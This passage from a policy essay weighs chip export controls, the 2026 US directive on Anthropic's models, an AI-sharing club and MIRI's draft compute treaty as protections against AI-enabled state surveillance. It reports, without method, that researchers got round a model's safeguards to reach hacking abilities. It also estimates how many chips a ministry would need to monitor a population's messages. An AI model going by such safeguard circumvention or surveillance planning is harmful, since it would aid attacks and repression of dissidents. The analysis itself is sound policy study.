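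Anthropic would also gain commercially from its proposals, which would deny computing power to competitors, punish them for copying its models and promote American AI abroad. But it has accepted some losses for its position. In September 2025 it stopped serving Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, and an executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, has the opposite interest and has pressed for permission to sell them. Either company may still be right, but the figures from both need checking.

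### From chips to arrests

Before the sale of a chip can lead to an arrest, someone has to train a model, run it and act on the results. Withholding the best chips prevents only the abuse that older or Chinese-made chips can't support, and whether those chips are good enough depends on the step.

Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power in a short time, and Chinese developers seem to need the best chips for it. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told the Hindustan Times, citing the White House, that the Chinese developer Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips. Anthropic cites reports that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, trained its latest model on banned American chips. Both claims are second-hand and come from supporters of controls, but they fit Anthropic's report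 that Chinese executives have complained that a shortage of computing power is holding them back.

Withholding chips may not keep AI from the police, because training a model has to succeed only once. The trained model is a file that its owner can copy to any number of police computers, and many developers publish theirs for anyone to download. If American controls stopped nine out of ten Chinese training runs but the tenth produced a good model, the police might be as well equipped as if the controls had stopped none.

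Chinese authorities already use language models to monitor what people write, though none of the projects described here clearly requires frontier chips. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked database of 133,000 examples for a system that used a language model to flag sensitive content, such as a complaint about police extorting money from businesses. In October, OpenAI said it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had wanted help proposing a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of the movements of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people. In December, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, reported that Chinese institutions were developing models for Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, partly to monitor speech and writing in them.

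A rough calculation, with invented requirements, shows why. Suppose a ministry wants a small language model to read 5,000 tokens (word fragments) a day from each of China's 1.4 billion people. The model has 8 billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, and performs about two operations per parameter for every token. The job takes about 1.1 × 10²³ operations a day. One Nvidia H200 chip, running at 40% of its maximum speed, performs about 6.8 × 10¹⁹ a day, so the ministry needs about 1,600 of them. The table also covers chips a quarter as fast and more demanding models.

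| Computing per token, compared with the small model | H200 chips needed | Slower chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1,600 | 6,500 |
| 10 times as much | 16,000 | 65,000 |
| 100 times as much | 160,000 | 650,000 |

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that the Chinese company Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If Huawei's chips work at about a quarter of the H200's speed, that is plenty for the small model and enough for one ten times as demanding, but far too few for one a hundred times as demanding. Chip controls can therefore do little to stop a ministry from flagging complaints about the police, but they could do much more to stop it from using the kind of model Amodei describes, which infers disloyalty from years of somebody's conversations. Even that protection may not last, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance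 from less computing power.

Propaganda also varies in how much computing power it needs. A model needs hardly any to write one post that millions of people read. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described documents from a Chinese company, GoLaxy, about tailoring propaganda to individuals in Hong Kong and Taiwan, though the company disputed their account. The kind of AI companion Amodei fears would have to talk to each person separately, day after day, and running hundreds of millions of them would take a great many chips.

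Drones carry their own processors, which must be small and light and use little power, unlike the data-centre chips that the United States restricts. According to Anthropic, the Chinese army already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Frontier chips would matter more for designing better drones, and for the central system that Amodei imagines directing millions of them. But no government seems to have replaced its riot police with armed machines yet, so the step that the full version of his argument depends on has the least evidence.

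### What the American rules are for

Human rights were a small but explicit part of the case for the October 2022 chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in the preamble to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that China was using AI to monitor and track its citizens "without regard for basic human rights". It also listed human rights among the foreign-policy interests behind the presumption of denial. But the formal ground for controlling the chips was regional stability, and the preamble covers nuclear weapons, missiles and military planning in much more detail than surveillance.

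In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule introducing case-by-case review for the H200 and similar or weaker chips. An exporter must confirm that the chips aren't for military, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological purposes, and that no organisation on the Entity List will use them, even remotely. No condition in the rule mentions the police or surveillance. The Entity List gives some protection, but a police bureau that isn't on it could apparently qualify.

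A law firm's summary on Mondaq (2026) predicts that officials will probably still refuse sales linked to surveillance. The conditions allow such refusals but don't require them. The human-rights review that BIS extended in 2020 to most goods that need a licence might have filled this gap, but the January rule's own review policy takes priority when an application falls under more than one, so the older review may not apply. The US government also has a new financial interest in the sales. The day after BIS released the rule, President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on chips of this kind that enter the United States on their way to foreign customers.

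BIS's interim rule of 19 November 2026 covers rented computing power. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips had been renting time on them in other countries, especially Southeast Asia. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a foreign data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or some twenty other places, nearly all of them under an American arms embargo. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that the threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100 or H200 chips. If a data centre's operator won't identify its customers, BIS will normally presume the exporter knew. Officials will review applications case by case.

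The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the formal ground is again regional stability, and officials chose these countries because they feared chips would be diverted from there to places such as China. *Controls In The Cloud* (1 December 2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations. The rule may still change, since BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

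Officials have defended the new rule as a security measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), refers to threats to American national security and doesn't mention people in China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the congressional Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule for protecting America's lead in AI and keeping chips from its "foremost enemy", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

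The details of the rule fit that explanation. A rule meant to protect people from their rulers would hardly single out Brazil, a democracy. The rule also exempts computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or content that users see. These systems are useless for designing missiles, but they could help a government shape public opinion.

### Whether repression abroad is America's business

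The protective argument doesn't depend on any threat to other countries, as long as the restriction costs American companies no more than is reasonable. Some people object that China's treatment of its own citizens threatens no one else, so other countries have no reason to interfere. Amodei and Anthropic both argue that repression spreads, because China sells surveillance technology to other autocracies.

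The cost to Nvidia has so far been bearable. In April 2025, the US government began to require licences for the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell, but its revenue that quarter was still 69% higher than a year earlier. That looks like the moderate sacrifice that Fabre thinks people can owe to strangers.

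The objection is stronger against the November rule, which also limits what a Malaysian data centre may do for a Chinese customer. The data centre's owners, like those of the Taiwanese factory, may have bought American technology before they knew of the limit.

### Substitutes, smuggling and rented chips

Opponents of chip controls also argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry, after which the United States would have no influence. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the controls. This is a good reply, although Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia presumably help Huawei by buying its chips instead.

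Anthropic also cites an analysis in which Huawei's chips provide 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If Nvidia's output tripled between those years, Huawei's could fall from 4% to 2% of it and still grow by half. That would widen the American lead but leave people in China more exposed to surveillance, because the number of chips a ministry needs to read their messages doesn't depend on Nvidia's output. Beraja and his co-authors found that the police already buy face recognition technology from Chinese firms.

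Smugglers also weaken the controls. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. In 2025, researchers at CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Most of these chips probably went to companies, but if one ministry had received 140,000 chips as fast as the H200, it would have had nearly enough for the most demanding model in the table.

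Renting chips was simpler than smuggling them, and BIS had advised that providing computing power was not an export. But in the preamble to the November rule, BIS claims that its 2023 controls already covered chips supplied to a foreign data centre whose main user is a Chinese company. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier supported a bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. Fedasiuk says the department's lawyers concluded in the mid-2000s that it had no such authority. If a court agreed, it could strike down part of the rule. Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States, because the rule covers only foreign data centres.

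Chip controls may also fail to limit the security services, because the government of a country short of chips can influence who gets them and is unlikely to put those services last. If a restriction cut China's supply by 80%, the police might still get all the chips they wanted, while hospitals, universities and private companies bore the whole loss. A defender of controls can answer that the police depend on those companies for software, so the shortage will eventually affect the police too. That is probably true of tools that require new frontier models, but not of software the police already have.

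By the break-even calculation, a restriction could be worthwhile even if it prevented only a small share of decades of entrenched authoritarian rule, but supporters still have to say which repression a shortage of chips would prevent. The most plausible answer is the heavy use of computationally demanding models on hundreds of millions of people over the next few years.

### What everyone else would lose

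Ordinary people in China would lose something from a ban, and if Amodei's own predictions are right, they could lose a great deal. He thinks powerful AI might make economies grow by 10 to 20% a year, and he expects enormous advances in medicine. An AI that could entrench a dictatorship could probably also cure diseases, so if the technology is more powerful, a ban might prevent more harm but would also withhold more benefit.

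Suppose access to the chips would raise China's growth from 5% to 10% a year, and a ban delayed that growth by two years. At the end of those two years, Chinese incomes would be about 9% lower than they would have been without the ban. The loss would fall on 1.4 billion people, most of whom would never have had trouble with the police.

Some of the benefits of AI would reach people in China even without the chips. A Chinese patient can take a drug that scientists in Boston discovered using AI, and a Chinese school can use a domestic model that is a year or two behind. But Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models in China, so people there can't simply use American services instead. Amodei himself writes that regulation should impose the least burden needed to do its job. A ban on sales to every buyer in a country is hard to reconcile with that principle, unless narrower measures would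 fail.

### Would a more secure regime repress less?

Governments often repress people because they feel threatened, so a richer and more secure regime might repress them less. South Korea and Taiwan grew rich under dictatorships and then became democracies. China grew several times richer after joining the World Trade Organization in 2001, but it has not become a democracy so far, and it began mass detentions in Xinjiang in about 2017.

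Prosperity and surveillance may secure a regime in different ways. In a 2021 study, the political scientist Xu Xu compared Chinese counties that had received digital surveillance systems with counties that hadn't yet. After the systems arrived, local governments spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public services. Xu argues that officials who don't know who their opponents are have to keep everyone reasonably content. Once they can identify their opponents, they can arrest a few people and spend less on the rest.

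If he's right, AI could make the Chinese government more secure and its treatment of people worse. The study covers much older technology, so it is only a rough guide. Better surveillance might eventually lead to fewer arrests, but that should not count as an improvement if the reason is that nobody dares to protest.

### Measures short of a ban

One alternative to a ban is to let Chinese customers rent chips in foreign data centres under supervision. The provider can cut off a customer who misuses a rented chip, but nobody can recall a chip that is already in China. A security ministry is also unlikely to send its files on dissidents to a data centre in Oregon, where American officials might read them, while a hospital might accept that risk for its research. Supervised renting could therefore help many of the people a ban would hurt, while giving little help to the police.

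Withholding chips does not stop a company from renting them abroad, training a model and taking the model home, as Moonshot reportedly did in Thailand. A data centre's operator may not be able to tell what a customer's program is for, but can see how many chips the customer is using and for how long, which is usually enough to notice a large training run. Governments could therefore require licences only for large rentals.

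The November rule comes fairly close to this, although its threshold counts all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. If one company were already renting 700 H200 chips there, a hospital renting another 100 would take the data centre over the limit.

Limits on end users would be an even smaller change. BIS could add the police, the state security services and their surveillance contractors to the uses and users that the January rule excludes, without having to refuse any hospital. But the limit would be hard to enforce. BIS argued in 2022 that the close ties between China's civilian and military industries made it hard to tell what an item was for, and it is also hard to tell what a cloud company with police customers uses its chips for. The company might also keep the chips and give the police a trained model. The January rule bars buyers that rent out their chips from passing models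 trained on them to anyone the exporter hasn't disclosed, unless BIS agrees. But American inspectors have little chance of finding a copied file on a police computer in China.

A limit on quantity would be easier to check, because inspectors wouldn't need to know what each buyer was doing. The January rule limits the computing power of each product's exports to China to half that of its sales within the United States, so the limit rises whenever American customers buy more. A limit meant to protect people in China would be fixed, large enough for medical research and university teaching but too small for training frontier models or using very demanding ones to monitor the whole population. It couldn't prevent simpler surveillance of text, which needs only a few thousand chips. A complete ban probably couldn't either, because Huawei already makes more than enough chips.

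## Worldwide and treaty limits on powerful AI

When a restriction is aimed at one country, its government can still rent, smuggle or copy what it can't buy. The American government has twice tried to cover the whole world instead, first by sorting countries into tiers and then by requiring a licence for every foreigner. Researchers have also proposed a club whose members would share AI with each other and deny it to outsiders, and a treaty that would limit everyone. Wider limits are harder to get round, but they burden more people who have little to fear from their rulers, and a treaty needs the signatures of rulers whom supporters of protective restrictions distrust.

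### Three tiers of countries

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. *Rationed Intelligence* (2026), an essay by the law student Shivam Kumar on Völkerrechtsblog, describes the rule's three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and eighteen close allies | No licence needed |
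| 2 | Everyone else | About 50,000 chips of the H100 class per country for 2025–2027 |
| 3 | Twenty-three countries under arms embargoes, including China | Presumption of denial |

A Tier 2 government could double its cap by agreeing to align its export controls with American security standards. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips didn't count towards the cap, which would have spared most universities and hospitals. The foreign direct product rule extended the limits to chips made in Taiwan, and a foreign firm that broke the limits risked being added to the Entity List.

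The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Weights are a model's trained parameters, and anyone who has them could use them to run the model. This was the first American export control on model weights (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*).

A White House fact sheet listed mass surveillance among the dangers of powerful AI, alongside weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, so protecting people from their own governments was one of the announced reasons for the limits. But the tiers don't fit that purpose. Portugal and Switzerland were in Tier 2 with Saudi Arabia and Egypt, and a Tier 2 government could qualify for more chips by securing them better, regardless of how it treated its prisoners.

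The caps were also too high to protect anyone from surveillance. By the earlier calculation, a ministry would need about 160,000 H200 chips to read everyone's messages in China with the most demanding model considered. A country of 50 million people would need only about 5,700, so a cap of 50,000 would allow almost nine times as many as necessary. For a simpler model, a single small order would be more than enough. The caps make better sense as a way to stop Tier 2 countries from training rival frontier models or passing chips to China. Most of the burden would have fallen on companies and researchers in those countries, few of whom gained any protection from their rulers.

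Kumar mainly objects that Tier 2 countries had no right to an explanation and no forum for appeals. He thinks that rationing chips according to one state's security preferences undermines the sovereign equality of states and their right to development. He admits that any fairer system would still sort countries, and that technologically stronger states would have more say over the criteria. His objection to the missing explanation seems stronger than his objection to sorting. A state may owe buyers no reasons for merely declining to sell them its own goods, but it should be able to give reasons when it tells a Taiwanese factory whom it may supply.

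In May 2025, before the rule's main obligations took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and wouldn't enforce it. It said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The rule wasn't formally rescinded until the chip rule of November 2026, which also removed the control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight.

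### A licence for every foreigner

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. It required the company to get a licence before providing its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

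The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for something. Just Security notes that the department has often sent such letters to chip exporters about particular Chinese customers, but it had never used one to cover all foreigners.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One lets officials impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets them require a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will get it. Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Lutnick cited this risk in the letter. Both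 grounds concern security rather than how any government treats its citizens.

According to public reporting, officials acted after an American company told them that researchers had found a way round the models' safeguards. This gave access to the models' full hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern, that the technique it had seen exposed only minor flaws, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic was not a neutral judge, since it had suddenly lost its best products, but the government published no evidence that would let anyone check Anthropic's account.

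Lawyers disagreed about whether the department had the power to do this. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was more skeptical, because users receive answers to their questions but never the model itself. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside.

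Whatever the directive's legal merits, protecting people from illiberal rulers can't justify it. Suppose a hospital in Copenhagen was using Fable to summarise medical research. The Danish government was unlikely to use the model to hunt down dissidents, so the first premise of the protective argument is false for Denmark, and withholding Fable from the hospital doesn't protect Danes from their government. The same is true for users in Tokyo and Berlin. Anthropic had already refused to serve Chinese-owned companies, so many of the people it newly cut off lived under governments not criticised in the letter.

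A defender could reply that the rule had to cover Danes because a Chinese intelligence officer might open an account in Denmark. There could even be a protective reason to stop him, since spyware makers use unknown software flaws to break into dissidents' phones. That would be a reason to check who customers are and to refuse security services and their suppliers. It would justify cutting off the hospital only if no such check could work, and then only until one was designed.

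Officials found milder measures within weeks. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted some trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos for American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, and foreign users had Fable back by 1 July, with tighter safeguards. The people most useful to American security regained access first, while someone like an exiled journalist worried about spyware on her phone had to wait.

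### The view from dependent countries

French president Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight. Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argues in *The Anthropic episode* against reading the directive as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He may well be right, but a company whose software stopped working mid-task would have had the same problem whatever the intention.

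Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI to satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe, though a US ally, built its own system, Galileo. Few countries can do the same with AI, because two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access, pool their resources, and keep some open-weight models in reserve. Anyone can download these models, and the leading ones are now Chinese.

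Open-weight models affect how much abuse a worldwide restriction can prevent. In July 2026, British and American government testers assessed one such model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, on a simulated attack with 32 steps. It trailed the leading American models, but not enormously, reaching step 17 on average compared with their 28.5. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Nobody can withdraw an open model from people who have already downloaded it, whether they work for a hospital or a secret police force. If closed American models seem unreliable, more governments, abusive or not, will prefer open ones.

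### Sharing AI inside a club

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI who had worked for OpenAI, proposed a more cooperative design in the Lawfare article *Chips for Peace* (2024). Member countries would regulate their own developers of frontier AI to protect public safety and global security. They would share the benefits of safe systems widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also use export controls on chips and better security against theft to stop non-members from undercutting these commitments. He expects the United States and its allies to lead.

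The title echoes "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech about sharing civilian nuclear technology. The bargain resembles the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognised five states as nuclear powers. All the other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

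Nearly every country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes it very different from the Diffusion Rule. Members accepted their unequal positions, although many have complained ever since that the nuclear powers kept their weapons. Kumar points out that those powers also sit permanently on the IAEA's board. Members of O'Keefe's club would also have agreed to their limits, and would get AI in return.

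The nuclear bargain wasn't designed to protect people from their rulers. Iraq under Saddam Hussein and Romania under Nicolae Ceaușescu had the same right to reactors as Sweden. That was tolerable because a power station is not much use for repression. But an AI service that summarises hospital documents can also summarise intercepted letters for the police, so sharing it with an illiberal regime could put its own people at risk.

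AI is also harder to inspect than nuclear material. IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium and seal containers, and the difference between reactor fuel and bomb material is physical. Members under O'Keefe's proposal could check that a developer had tested a model for dangerous abilities, but they wouldn't learn whom the interior ministry had used it to search for. They would learn more if they shared AI as a remote service and kept the weights, because the provider could look for signs of abuse and close the account. The events of June 2026 suggest why a country might not want to join on those terms.

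Whom the club protects depends on its admission rules. If any government can join by regulating its developers, the club protects people from dangerous AI but not from their own police. If the club excludes illiberal regimes, their people lose the shared benefits, and the regimes have more reason to build their own systems. The club could instead admit illiberal regimes that gave up mass surveillance and let outsiders verify that they had. This offer would work best on governments that badly wanted AI and had no other supplier.

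Membership conditions tend to lose their force once a country has joined. The European Union requires candidates to be democracies, and Hungary qualified and joined in 2004. In 2018, the European Parliament began proceedings against Hungary over threats to the rule of law, but the strongest sanction, suspending its vote, required all the other members to agree, and they never did. An AI club could cut off a member more easily if its contracts allowed this, though a member that had already copied the technology would have little to lose.

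### A limit on everyone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, believes that the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, could well kill everyone. In November 2025, members of its technical governance team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would start with a coalition led by the United States and China, and would limit how much computation anyone could use to train a model.

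| Computation used in training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | Allowed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed under monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

The upper limit is a hundredth of the Diffusion Rule's threshold for model weights. People could keep using existing models. The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, such as work on training powerful models with far fewer chips.

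Inspectors would rely mainly on keeping track of AI chips. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips to a declared site that inspectors could monitor. This limit would make cheating with a single small cluster slow, because 16 H100s would take about two and a half years to perform 10²⁴ operations at the speed assumed in the earlier calculations. Someone who could link a hundred such clusters might cheat much faster, so inspectors would also have to follow chips from the factory.

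At declared sites, inspectors would have to tell training apart from ordinary use. Yonadav Shavit described one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the weights it is working on. The owner later gives inspectors a record of how the model was trained, and they rerun small parts of the training to see whether the results match the fingerprints. This could reveal a forbidden training run without making the model public, but it requires chips that inspectors can trust.

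Research is harder to inspect than chips, so the draft treaty relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to monitor it. Members would also deny chips to countries that didn't join. If a government was building something dangerous, members could escalate from trade restrictions to sabotage and, as a last resort, force. Using force would raise the same problems as preventive war, and people who never agreed to the treaty could die enforcing or resisting it.

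Other proposals are more limited. In March 2023, an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, called on developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. The developers did not pause. Later that year, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty with a global cap on training computation, emergency plans and protection for whistleblowers. In November 2026, Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the US House of Representatives, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

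### Protection from liberal governments and companies

An export restriction leaves the exporting state free to use what it denies to others. This is a serious gap if AI in the hands of rulers is as dangerous as supporters of the protective argument believe. If a system can replace police officers and censors, an American president could use it against Americans, and a company could use it against everyone.

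A universal limit on powerful AI would protect people from all governments, because nobody would be allowed to build the restricted systems. It would also avoid the double standards of a restriction that exempts friendly governments. For example, if American inspectors checked data centres in China, the United States would have to let Chinese inspectors check data centres in Virginia.

However, the protection would cover only future AI. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token of text, so an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, which is below MIRI's limit. A model of that size could read everyone's messages in China on about 1,600 chips. The ministry would have to keep those chips at a declared site, but the inspectors would be looking for illegal training and wouldn't check whose messages the model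 was reading.

The limit would burden everyone, including people who would never have suffered any abuse. If powerful AI could find cures, patients in Denmark and China would both wait longer for them. The burden wouldn't be entirely equal, because the limit would leave most of the world's chips in the two countries that have them now. Still, if a patient in Lagos loses a cure because nobody may build the system, she can't say that others are getting rich at her expense, as she could if Americans kept the system to themselves, though the difference may not comfort her much.

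### A treaty needs the rulers' consent

A government whose police read its citizens' messages won't sign a treaty whose stated purpose is to protect those citizens from it. Even a weak veto can stop an agreement. Kumar notes that the Wassenaar Arrangement's consensus rule has let Russia block new controls on advanced chips since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. A treaty on powerful AI without China would leave out the country that the argument for protecting people abroad is mostly about.

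Such a treaty therefore has to offer rulers something they want for themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler values staying in power at 100 and expects powerful AI to add security worth 20. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that nobody will be able to control the AI and he will lose everything, his expected loss is 10, which is less than the gain of 20, so he refuses to sign. If he thinks the chance is 30%, his expected loss is 30, so he signs.

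The ruler gives no weight to his subjects' safety, and the more a technology would entrench him, the less willing he is to give it up. If AI could replace most of his police, it might be worth 40 to him instead of 20, and he would refuse even at 30%. This is the worst feature of the treaty route, because agreement is hardest to reach where people most need the protection. Rivalry is the main thing that helps, because a ruler who expects a foreign enemy to get powerful AI first has a further reason to accept a limit that stops them both.

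People can still gain from a treaty that nobody negotiated for their sake. In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The Soviet government had exposed people in Kazakhstan to fallout since 1949 without their consent, and they had no way to stop it. Under the treaty, the Soviet government moved its tests underground, which spared them most of the fallout. France and China didn't sign, and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

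A security agreement can sometimes include a promise about rights. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the Soviet Union accepted clauses on human rights partly because it wanted the West to recognise Europe's post-war borders. Dissidents in Moscow and Prague then formed groups to hold their governments to the text. The clauses gave them an argument to use but little protection, and the Soviet authorities imprisoned or exiled most of the Moscow group, which disbanded in 1982. Negotiators of an AI treaty could seek a similar promise, such as one not to use declared data centres to track peaceful critics. If China refused to sign because of that promise, they would have to drop it, provided they believed the shared danger was grave enough.

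### What enforcement could do to the people it protects

A treaty that limits AI would require governments to find out who owns powerful computers and what the owners do with them. Some governments would welcome this power because they could use it against their critics. An interior ministry could search a human rights group's office for unregistered chips, or accuse a programmer who helped protesters of illegal AI research.

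Rules against terrorist financing have had this effect. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, told countries to keep terrorists from raising money through charities. In response, Turkey passed a law in 2020 that gave its interior ministry wide powers over organisations of all kinds, including the power to replace board members charged with terrorism, as critics of the government often are.

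Defenders of a compute limit can reply that inspecting data centres is much less intrusive than inspecting people. Hardly anyone keeps 16 H100 chips at home, since they cost several hundred thousand dollars. Inspectors could count chips and check fingerprints without reading messages. Inspections might even give people a little protection from an illiberal regime, if it had to let foreigners into its data centres and allow its engineers to report violations.

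The reply holds for the first few years, but *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that the computation needed for a given performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate it would fall by a factor of 64 in four years. To keep the same level of AI out of reach, MIRI's upper limit would have to fall from 10²⁴ operations to about 1.6 × 10²², and the limit on clusters from 16 chips to a quarter of one chip, so inspections would have to cover ordinary people's computers.

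The draft therefore also bans some research into more efficient methods, so that the thresholds can stay where they are. Enforcing that ban means monitoring researchers themselves, because their ideas are in their heads. If a treaty lasts for decades, the authorities will have to monitor either more computers or more people, and a liberal state with independent courts can do both more safely than an illiberal one. MIRI's draft acknowledges that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective, and it seems fair to count the extra surveillance among the agreement's drawbacks.

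In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an extreme case, a technology so destructive and so easy to make that only constant surveillance of everyone could prevent disaster. He didn't claim that such a technology exists. Someone who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone might accept a lot of surveillance to prevent it, but could no longer recommend the treaty as a way to free people from surveillance.

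### Whether chip controls make a treaty harder

If protecting people requires an agreement with China, export controls on China could do harm by making one less likely. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant whose firm advises companies on China, and Alvin Wang Graylin argued in MIT Technology Review in 2025 that the controls destroy the trust that joint safety work needs. Chinese officials who have watched the United States withhold chips to stay ahead may suspect that a limit on training has the same purpose. If the controls also push China to make its own chips, foreign inspectors would find those chips harder to track because they would never pass through a foreign factory.

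Amodei and other supporters of chip controls argue that a lead gives democracies time to be careful. An American government that is only a month ahead is unlikely to agree to pause, and a Chinese government that is far behind might welcome a limit on both countries. Governments could also offer to ease the controls in exchange for a treaty. The most advanced chip production relies on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, so the restrictions could supply some of the records that a treaty's inspectors would need.

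The Cold War suggests that embargoes and agreements can coexist. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the test ban in 1963 and limited their missiles in 1972 while CoCom's embargo was in force. A restriction with an openly protective purpose did worse. The Jackson–Vanik amendment, which became American law in January 1975 and was meant mainly to help Soviet Jews, denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. The Soviet government cancelled a trade agreement within days. About 35,000 Jews had left the country in 1973, but only about 13,000 left in 1975. The fall began before the law passed, so the law can't have caused all of it, and talks on missiles continued. But the Soviet government seems to have tolerated an embargo imposed on it as an enemy more easily than a trade restriction meant to change how it treated its citizens.

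In 2026, restrictions and talks continued together, though each hindered the other. American negotiators left chip controls out of their September proposal to China for an AI alert system, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. On 16 November, three days before Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen, the United States announced its rule on rented chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but the meeting went ahead. The talks also influenced the restrictions. Asked about tougher limits, Trump said he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there", according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

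This is reasonable evidence that chip controls don't prevent talks, but weak evidence that they do no damage, since nobody knows what the two governments would have agreed without them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the two countries could achieve together. He attributed this to competition, since China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If so, lifting the controls might make China friendlier but would also bring it closer to the lead.

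Relaxing the controls may not bring China back to foreign chips either. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was building up its own industry. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he thinks that industry is probably many years behind.

### Where the US–China talks stand

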